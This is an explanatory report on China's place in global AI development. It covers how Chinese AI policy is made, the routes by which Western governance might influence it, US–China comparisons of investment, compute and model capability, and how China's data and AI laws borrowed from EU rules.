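# China's role in future AI development, and whether Western governance can shape Chinese AI policy

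## What it would mean to shape China's AI policy from outside

China is the second-largest developer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), after the United States. Its government writes its own AI rules, and its companies release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the right hardware can download, run and alter. Governments in the United States and Europe have passed laws, restricted chip sales and held summits, partly to influence how AI develops worldwide. Scholars and officials disagree about whether any of this changes what the Chinese government does.

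Some people argue that Western rules are pointless if China ignores them, since the rules would slow American and European companies while Chinese developers carried on. Others think foreigners can persuade, press or bargain with Beijing. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, holds a position somewhere in between. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the US-China summit of May 2026, he predicted that the measures that matter most will be domestic ones on each side, not promises traded between them. He still thinks contact can spread warnings and testing methods. People also disagree about whether China's own rules mean anything. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* describes American commentators who dismiss them because Xi Jinping, China's leader, and the Chinese Communist Party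 can disregard them at will.

"Western governance efforts" is a loose label for the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk; US export controls, which ban or require licences for the sale of advanced chips to China; voluntary safety commitments by AI companies; the international summits that began in Britain in 2023; and talks between officials. The governments behind these efforts often want different things. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa notes that the US government's AI Action Plan is a programme of deregulation aimed at "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The EU chose to regulate. An American official might therefore count a slower Chinese industry as success, while a European official might want a Chinese law resembling the AI Act. Joint action can hide this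 difference. The Dutch government restricted exports by ASML, which makes chip-making machines, but *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) attributes the decision to American pressure.

### How China makes AI policy

The Party has final authority and works through committees inside the ministries and commissions above them. Xi and the other top leaders set a direction and approve results, but they usually leave the writing of AI rules to ministries and agencies. The table shows the division of labour as Sheehan describes it. The Politburo is the Party's top leadership body, and the Standing Committee is its most senior group.

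| Body | Work on AI | Link to the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| State Council (the cabinet) | Issues the big national plans | Premier Li Qiang heads it |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules; runs compulsory registration and testing of models | Serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy between ministries | Close ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng, a Politburo member |
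| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on science; funds national projects | Serves as the office of a Party commission under Ding Xuexiang of the Standing Committee |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes AI in industry; does technical work behind the rules | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member, oversees it |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts AI diplomacy, through its arms control department | Works alongside the Party's foreign affairs commission |

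These bodies disagree. The CAC favours stricter regulation, while the science and industry ministries lean towards leniency, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek note. The NDRC gained influence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and Chinese leaders saw how far their own companies lagged. It has since signed major AI rules second, after the CAC, and signing order reflects rank in the Chinese bureaucracy. Its coordinating role was never public, though, and Sheehan could not establish how well the coordination works. The bodies often issue documents jointly. In May 2026, for example, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued opinions on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) called the pairing of faster development with stronger security a familiar formula.

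Below the ministries, standards bodies turn general duties into tests that a company can pass or fail. The most important for AI is TC260, a committee under the CAC whose members have included people from companies such as Tencent and SenseTime. Provinces and cities also matter because they provide much of the money. Cheng (2025) found that local governments act as investors, regulators and buyers of AI at once, and that as regulators they rely more on financial support than on commands to bring companies into line with Beijing's objectives. In some pilot zones, they also let companies sidestep rules that would delay a new technology.

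Scholars, journalists and companies also play a part in making China's AI policy. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces two early rules from their text back to their origins and describes a "policy funnel" of four layers: events in the economy and society, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" where people outside government argue over proposals, and the bureaucracies that draft the rules. Proposals move back and forth between the layers in no fixed order. In 2020, for example, a magazine article about how algorithms were pushing food delivery workers into danger caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for such workers to a draft rule. Participants in these debates also follow American and European debates closely and adapt what they find useful.

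A foreigner who wants to affect Chinese AI policy has several places to try. But Sheehan thinks the people best placed to talk with Americans often have little real power, and more powerful people often lack the experience or the wish to talk.

### What the Chinese government says it wants

The first stated aim is economic growth through wide use of AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the main programme for this, "AI Plus", in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The programme covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation, and the NDRC coordinates it. It aims for uptake of "smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In December 2026, *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gave an NDRC figure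 of over 80% for the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries. This does not show that China has already met the 2027 target, because the two percentages measure different things and Xinhua did not explain what counts as penetration.

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the current five-year plan in March 2026. By Chorzempa's count, the plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one. Much of the added material concerns self-reliance. The English text, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, includes commitments to national clusters of compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), domestic high-end chips, and an "independent, controllable" combination of hardware and software. It also includes a brief commitment to explore paths towards general AI. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, reports in its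 *China Bulletin April 2 2026* that Chinese leaders have pressed AI companies to use domestic hardware but have not applied the same pressure to how they train their models.

Social and political control is a third aim, and the oldest concern behind the CAC's rules. The plan includes using AI for public security and for policing online content, and it still requires companies to register their algorithms with the state. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that China's rules concentrate on information control and data protection, whereas a new Californian law requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or causes many deaths.

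China's aims do include safety in that Californian sense. The plan provides for risk management throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In July 2026 an NDRC official promised faster work on AI legislation and said that AI must remain under human control, according to *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026), a notice in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. China still has no general AI law. Scholars have drafted versions of one, but these have no legal force, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in official use it includes national security and regime stability. A Chinese promise of AI *anquan* may therefore concern runaway systems, forbidden political content, or both.

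These aims conflict, and the balance between them has shifted several times. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divided the years since 2017 into four periods and found that the Party tightened control when it felt technologically strong and the economy was growing, as in 2020 to 2022, and loosened it when China seemed to be behind and growth faltered, as after ChatGPT. Since early 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, China has had strong AI companies but a weak economy, so the two conditions favor opposite policies. Four periods are a small sample, but the pattern matters for any claim of foreign influence because it explains large swings in Chinese policy mostly by conditions inside China.

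### Five channels of influence

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one country to another "policy diffusion." Western efforts to govern AI could reach China by five routes.

Coercion means harming the other side or taking something away from it without its consent, as the United States does when it withholds advanced chips. It can work as a threat, where the target can avoid the harm by changing course, or as denial, which aims to leave the target less capable whatever it decides.

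Market access gives foreign governments leverage over Chinese companies that want to sell abroad. A Chinese developer might, for instance, adapt its product to the EU's AI Act to keep European customers. Scholars use the term "Brussels effect" for cases where foreign companies or governments adopt EU rules because the EU market is too valuable to lose. Capital markets could give similar leverage. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 286 Chinese companies on US stock exchanges. But the pressure falls on companies first, and they can follow foreign rules abroad without any change in Chinese law.

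Imitation requires no foreign pressure. Chinese officials or scholars copy a foreign rule because they judge it useful, though its drafters may never have considered China. For example, Chinese scholars took the idea of graded risk tiers from the EU for one draft AI law.

Outsiders can use persuasion to change what Chinese decision-makers believe about the facts or about which goals are worth pursuing. Foreign scientists try this when they argue to Chinese colleagues that advanced AI could escape human control.

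Bargaining is an exchange that either side can refuse. An example is offering China a possible seat in an international network of AI safety institutes if it founds its own.

In practice the channels overlap. A threat can lead to a negotiation, and Chinese regulators may later want to copy a rule that Chinese companies first encountered in a foreign market. It is still useful to assess the channels separately, because the failure of one is little evidence that the others have failed. Even if chip controls had no effect on Chinese safety rules, for example, Chinese regulators might still be borrowing from EU rules.

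### How to tell whether influence has happened

From here on, "influence" means that Chinese policy differs from what it would have been without the outside effort. Nobody can observe what the policy would have been, so researchers have to infer it. A resemblance between a Chinese rule and a foreign one is not enough to show influence, because at least three other explanations could account for it.

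One explanation is that governments facing the same problem reached the same answer. Face-swapping videos spread through China and alarmed Chinese regulators, who would have had reason to act against deepfakes whatever other governments did. In DigiChina's forum, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes a Chinese habit of "trigger-based" regulation, in which officials let a technology grow and step in once concrete risks emerge. A Chinese rule may therefore follow a foreign one by a year simply because the harm took a year longer to appear in China.

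Domestic politics also shapes China's AI policy. In 2023 the CAC published a very strict draft rule on generative AI and softened it within three months. Foreign competition was part of the background, but the Carnegie Endowment attributes many of the changes to public criticism from Chinese scholars and quiet lobbying by companies such as Baidu.

Chinese officials may also have adopted the vocabulary of international safety debates without any change in what companies and regulators do. The double meaning of *anquan* makes this easy to miss. It is harder to fake evidence of changed conduct, such as budgets, tests that models sometimes fail, penalties, and releases that companies delay.

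Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish between these explanations. A Chinese proposal that predates the foreign effort cannot have resulted from it. An unusual detail that a Chinese rule shares with only one foreign law is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared general principle. People who took part can explain their motives, although they may have reasons to exaggerate or hide a foreign source's role. It also helps to compare China's policy on an issue where outsiders pressed it with its policy on a similar issue where they did not.

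China's AI safety institute is a mixed case. By Sheehan's account, which rests partly on what people involved told him, China did not want to be left out of the network that the United States was assembling in 2024, and foreign contacts said it would not be considered without an institute. Chinese experts who cared about safety used this opening to press their government, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to own the new body. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which is made up of existing organisations, launched in February 2025. It would probably not have appeared when it did without the prospect of joining the network, so outside influence seems to have made a difference, though it relied heavily on domestic advocates. It is less clear whether China's conduct changed, because Sheehan found it unclear that the association has any power beyond what its members already had.

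This definition excludes foreign effects that did not come from attempts at governance. ChatGPT probably changed Chinese AI policy more than any foreign law had by then, but it doesn't count because it was a product. The definition does include governance efforts that move policy in a direction their makers did not want. If chip controls made Chinese leaders more determined to do without American technology, that counts as influence, though not as a success for anyone who hoped for cooperation.

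Chip controls also illustrate the difference between what China wants and what it can do. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, again in the DigiChina forum, argues that the controls pushed the five-year plan towards getting more from the hardware China already has by pooling compute nationally, restraining local governments from building wasteful data centres, and moving companies onto shared cloud services. If she is right, outside pressure changed Chinese policy without changing the goal of leading in AI. Such an effect lasts only as long as the shortage, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that observers at Shanghai's main AI conference in July 2026 already saw Chinese developers adapting around it. A change in what Chinese leaders want could outlast any shortage, but it is much harder to detect from outside. Chip supplies and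 model performance are evidence of ability, while evidence of aims has to come from choices that Chinese officials and companies make when they could have done otherwise.

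## Economic statistics: how large a part China plays in AI

China's AI industry is far ahead of any third country's, but the size of its gap with the United States depends on the measure. The table compares the two countries on five common ones. The figures for investment and models come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The data-centre capacity figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), and those for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, are forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

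| Measure | United States | China | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | 52 gigawatts | 28 gigawatts | 1.9 to 1 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 to 1 |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 | about $32 trillion | about $21 trillion | 1.5 to 1 |
| GDP at purchasing power parity, 2026 | about $32 trillion | about $43.5 trillion | 0.7 to 1 |

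People can cite accurate investment figures to argue that China is hopelessly behind in AI, or an accurate model count to argue that it has nearly caught up. Investment is money that companies hope to turn into products, and some of it pays for equipment that will not run for years. The model count covers only models that developers have already released, and does not account for their quality or cost.

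### GDP at two sets of prices

Market rates convert yuan into dollars at the price currency traders pay. Purchasing power parity (PPP) uses the rate at which a basket of goods would cost the same in both countries. Rent, meals and labour are cheaper in China than in America, so a yuan buys more in China than its dollar value buys in America, and the Chinese economy looks about twice as large at PPP as at market rates.

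In IMF forecasts from October 2025, tabulated by StatisticsTimes (2026), the US economy in 2026 is $11.2 trillion larger than China's at market rates, while China's is $11.7 trillion larger at purchasing power parity (PPP). The European Union's economy is roughly $22 trillion at market rates, slightly larger than China's, and roughly $30 trillion at PPP, slightly smaller than America's. World output in 2026 is $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). China's share is therefore about 16% at market rates and 20% at PPP.

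A Chinese AI developer pays for engineers, builders and electricity at Chinese prices, so PPP better reflects how much of these it can afford. Market exchange rates are better for imported chips, which are priced in dollars. GDP is also a poor guide to strength in AI. The EU's economy is about as large as China's at market rates, yet Stanford HAI counted only two notable models from all of Europe in 2025, one British and one French.

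### Private money, state money and capital expenditure

The 23-to-1 ratio covers only what AI companies raise from private investors, so it leaves out Chinese state funds and what large companies in either country spend from their own revenue. A few very large fundraising rounds can also dominate the totals. Companies in California alone raised $218 billion in 2025, more than 17 times the Chinese total.

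Much of the state money flows through government guidance funds, which invest in industries that officials want to grow. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is $7.7 billion a year, and adding it to China's private investment would cut the American lead from 23:1 to about 14:1. If the funds invested it all in the last ten years of that period, the annual figure would be $18.4 billion and the lead about 9:1. These calculations are crude because they add an average from earlier years to the private total for 2025 and ignore American public money, but they suggest that state funds narrow the gap without closing it.

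In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Beraja, Peng and colleagues found that state funds tended to back firms that had produced less software than the ones private investors chose, but the state-backed firms grew faster after the investment. Private investors often followed the state's lead, especially when a firm with a weak record had won direct funding from its hometown government. Among AI firms with both kinds of backing, 71% took government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

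The economists think the state funds help to make up for private investors' lack of information. A local government may know more about a local firm than a distant investor does, so its investment works as a signal. Private investors might also follow because official backing makes a firm politically safer. Either way, some of China's $12.4 billion in private investment was probably made because the state invested first, so it is hard to treat private and state money as separate. It is unclear whether the resulting innovation was worth the cost.

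Large companies' capital expenditure, which is their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is even larger. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). That is nearly one and a half times all American private AI investment that year.

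Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. If Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu each spent the same, the four companies would spend about $70 billion a year, a sixth of the American figure.

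The difference is also large among start-ups. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But Chinese start-ups are finding new sources of money. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, which had risen to $65 billion by 17 July, according to the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Investors who value Zhipu at about 600 times its annual revenue will probably pay for a lot of computing, if it can get the chips. Money raised on a stock exchange doesn't count as private investment either, so the 23-to-1 ratio could become less informative as more Chinese developers go public.

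### Data centres, electricity and compute

The 52 and 28 gigawatts in the table are the power capacity of each country's data centres. The comparison is very different by number of buildings, since Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Capacity is the better measure because a count gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant campus. The capacity figures also cover ordinary computing, such as banking and video streaming, as well as AI. Stanford HAI puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, little more than a third of the combined American and Chinese total for data centres of all kinds.

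China's clearest physical advantage is electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and has added power stations quickly for decades. American electricity demand grew by 2% in 2025, more than three times the average rate of the previous decade, and data centres accounted for around half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

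American data centres also depend partly on Chinese suppliers. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a single rack of servers could have the same peak power demand as 65 households by 2027. Such racks need transformers and power electronics, some of which require critical inputs that only a few countries, notably China, produce. The Chinese government therefore has some leverage of its own over the construction of American data centres.

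China is much weaker in compute. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia supplied over 60% of this compute, while Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, has a small but growing share. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues surveyed the world's known AI supercomputers in 2025 and estimated that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. These shares are uncertain because owners keep some machines secret. American chip controls explain part of the gap, though analysts disagree about how much.

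China and the United States both rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip, including those Nvidia designs. National shares of compute therefore show which countries have bought the chips, not which could make them if trade stopped.

### Researchers, papers and patents

The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. These figures cover only new arrivals, so the existing US workforce could remain the largest for a long time. China has less need to attract researchers because it trains many of its own.

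China leads in the number of AI publications and in citations, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Its lead appears far greater in patents. China holds 74.2% of the world's AI patents but accounts for only 17.8% of AI publications, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026), which draws on the same Stanford data. However, more than half of patent citations go to American patents, which suggests that many Chinese patents cover small advances, or at least ones that other inventors have not built on.

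### Counting notable models

Stanford HAI takes its list of notable models from Epoch AI, a research institute that selects models for state-of-the-art results, historical importance or frequent citation. Epoch AI chooses the entries by hand, so the list does not cover every model. A model counts towards every country in which one of its authors works.

The United States and China produced most of the 95 notable models of 2025. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Alibaba ranks third partly because a company can release several models of different sizes, each of which counts as much as another company's costly flagship.

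Growth is also hard to judge from the list, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to it. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, but this appears to compare two editions of Stanford's report. The updated list shows fewer notable models released in 2025 than in 2024 for every major region, including China. Chinese output therefore probably did not double in a year, although both numbers were correct when Stanford HAI published them.

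### How many months behind?

Researchers often measure the capability gap between American and Chinese models by how many months ago American developers released a model as good as the best Chinese model today. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On that index, every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

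More recent figures from Epoch AI (2026) compare the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, with the best closed ones. Since January 2026 the open models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI also found that the leading score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months. The two estimates can differ because the lag in months depends on how fast the leading models have recently improved. After a rapid rise in the leading score, a model 8 points behind matches a leading model released quite recently.

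Other testers have found gaps of a similar size. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only hacking skills and found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

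Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, then released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which made it by far the largest open-weight model yet. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought it had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed. In *On Kimi K3*, he noted that its preliminary score on the Epoch index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and he expected it to perform worse in practice than on benchmarks. If he is right, K3 was the progress one should have expected from China by about that date.

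Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By the count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Self-reported scores like these may be somewhat high. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a small SPAR research project, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between Chinese and American companies.

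Hacking tests by the British and American governments showed a much wider gap on hard tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases. These were preliminary tests of one kind of skill, and the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Still, the results suggest that a model can be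 close to the frontier in everyday use and far from it on long or difficult work.

According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166 on the Epoch index, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models K3 had competed with in July. Later American models have scored higher. In September 2026 a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A range of four to nine months seems reasonable for the end of 2026, but only for released models, since outsiders cannot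 test those that either side keeps to itself.

The capability gap is small compared with the difference in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 120 times as much compute to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Their index scores were 147 and 145, with overlapping margins of error. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide difference in compute. Followers can save a lot of compute because they know which approaches work, can read published research, and can sometimes learn from the leader's outputs. Some of these savings would disappear if a Chinese developer had to find the next advance itself. A small capability gap is therefore stronger evidence that China can follow closely than that it could lead.

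### What the 2.7% gap meant

A widely quoted figure from Stanford's 2026 report is that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much like those of chess players, and the American model was 39 points ahead on a scale where top models score around 1,500.

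The percentage means very little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of the predictions but would shrink the gap from 2.7% to about 1.6%. The difference in points does have a meaning. If one model is *d* points ahead, the formula for its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With *d* at 39, people would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time. This lead is real but modest. It reflects what ordinary users like, and many of their questions are too easy to show a difference between two good models.

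The ranking behind the figure soon changed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July, placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). But Fable 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June, so passing Opus 4.8 did not put K3 at the top overall.

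*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, measured a gap of 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Only figures from the same series can show a trend, because the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. SPAR found that in March 2026 it could be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the method. Bloomberg's series shows China gaining, even though its 6% for June is higher than Stanford's 2.7% for March.

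### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models have spread widely among software developers. From 23 to 29 November 2026, Chinese models processed 165.94 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and American models 13.94 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026). Chinese models had by then led for 31 weeks in a row.

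The 12 to 1 ratio probably does not reflect worldwide use. Weekly tallies like this usually come from services that let developers reach many companies' models through one connection, so they miss people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies with their own contracts. The count is also very unstable. Use of Chinese models rose by 49% that week and use of American models fell by 27%, so the ratio had been about 6 to 1 a week earlier. That is too fast for millions of people to have changed their habits, but a few heavy users running automated jobs could have caused much of the swing.

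Usage figures, by contrast, leave out part of the Chinese models' reach, because people can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where nobody else can count how much they are used.

Even so, Chinese models have probably become more competitive. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in adoption and cost. By July 2026 Axios was reporting that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. A business that needs a good model for routine work may not care that a better one exists, particularly if it can alter the cheaper model and keep its data in-house. This gives Chinese developers influence abroad that their revenue does not reflect. Neither Beijing nor Washington can recall a model that people have already downloaded, which limits what any government can do afterwards.

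China also accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to CIW. Many of these robots use little or no advanced AI, but factories that already use robots are an obvious market for it.

### Size and outside pressure

An international agreement without China would exclude nearly a third of the notable models released in 2025 and most of the best open-weight ones. Whether such an agreement could work depends partly on how much a lead of four to nine months is worth, which researchers try to estimate with formal models of AI races. For now, the statistics make it implausible that other countries could govern advanced AI while treating China as a minor producer.

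China's resources also help it withstand pressure. If foreign investors withdraw, guidance funds and the Hong Kong stock exchange can replace some of their money. Developers shut out of Western markets still have customers in an economy of about $21 trillion. China would find it much harder to replace the most advanced chips, because their production depends on a Taiwanese company and on machines from American allies. The effect of pressure therefore probably depends on what it withholds, and a threat to cut off money looks particularly weak.

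China's size is much weaker evidence of what its leaders intend. The American and European economies are both very large, yet their governments took opposite approaches to AI. Counts of safety research are only slightly more helpful. According to CIW, China published 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025 and the United States 394, a sharp reversal from the year before. These counts show that Chinese researchers work on the subject, but not whether Chinese companies use the results or whether officials would delay a model because of them.

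A large economy does not prevent a government from adopting foreign ideas. North Korea has a tiny economy and has resisted outside pressure for decades. Any government can borrow a foreign rule with almost no effort, and the borrowing won't show up in economic statistics, though it might in the wording of the rules.

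## Comparing legal texts: what China's AI rules took from abroad

A legal scholar can test whether one country copied another's law by comparing the two texts, checking which draft came first, and looking for someone who introduced the idea from abroad. That person might be an official who cited the foreign law when presenting a bill, or an adviser who remembers recommending it. Similar wording is the easiest evidence to find, but it proves little by itself.

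Counting themes has the same weakness, because it shows what Chinese officials write about but not where they got their ideas. For example, Du's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), coded European, American and Chinese documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9% of the Chinese references to ways of regulating AI.

Matt Sheehan's Carnegie studies use a better method, which he calls reverse engineering. He breaks a finished regulation into its terms and requirements, then searches state media, scholarship and company reports for the earliest appearance of each. He also interviewed people who had advised the drafters. The method works well for finding when an idea entered public debate, but less well for showing why officials adopted the idea, because most of the drafting happens in private.

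### The data protection law and its European model

The clearest case of borrowing is China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which drew on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since May 2018. China's legislature published a first draft of the PIPL in October 2020 and passed the law in August 2021. The PIPL covers much of the data that companies use to train and run AI, and later AI rules cite it.

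| | EU: GDPR | China: PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies covered | Those that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour | Those that offer goods or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour |
| Automated decisions | People can generally refuse purely automated decisions that significantly affect them | People can refuse such decisions and demand an explanation; companies may not set unreasonably different prices |
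| Sending data abroad | Allowed if the destination or a contract protects the data adequately | Requires a state security assessment, certification or a standard contract; some data must stay in China |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly turnover | 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly turnover |
| Supervision | Independent authorities | The CAC and other government departments |

Some of the similarities are too specific to be chance. Both laws use the same two tests to decide which foreign companies they cover, and both make those companies appoint a local representative. The official explanation of the first draft also named the EU among those that had made such rules earlier, and said the draft drew on useful practice abroad. The percentage fine is weaker evidence of borrowing, because China's Anti-Monopoly Law had tied fines to turnover since 2008.

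China would probably have passed a data law anyway, since more than 140 countries and regions already had one. The GDPR influenced the law's form, but Chinese drafters made large changes. They left out "legitimate interests", which lets European companies use data without consent if their reasons outweigh the person's interests. They also treated data exports partly as a national security matter and authorised retaliation against countries whose data rules discriminate against China.

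The most important change is that the PIPL leaves the state to supervise itself. The law applies to state bodies, which must stay within their legal powers and tell people when they process their data, unless the law requires secrecy or telling them would get in the way of the body's work. When a state body breaks the rules, a higher state body orders it to stop, and a citizen with a complaint about official surveillance has to take it to another part of the same party-state. European governments have exemptions too, since a separate directive covers police work and national security is outside EU law. But independent authorities supervise most European public bodies, and courts can overrule them.

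### Recommendation algorithms and the registry

China has since issued more than half a dozen binding national rules on AI. The table shows the main ones.

| Rule | Draft | In force | Main duties for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | Let users switch recommendations off; promote approved content; protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets |
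| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2022 | January 2023 | Label synthetic content; review prompts and outputs; block fake news |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | Register and test models before public release; screen training data |
| Content labelling | September 2024 | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden metadata to AI-generated content |
| Human-like companion services | December 2025 | July 2026 | Help users in danger; remind users to take breaks; offer no virtual partners or relatives to minors |

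The rule on recommendation algorithms grew out of a domestic dispute about news, so China needed no foreign model to prompt it. Toutiao, a ByteDance app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader, was China's most popular news app by 2016. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The Party's newspaper, People's Daily, replied that editors were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores remove Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan concludes that the Party objected because it could always hold an editor responsible for a prominent story, whereas Toutiao let an algorithm decide which stories to promote.

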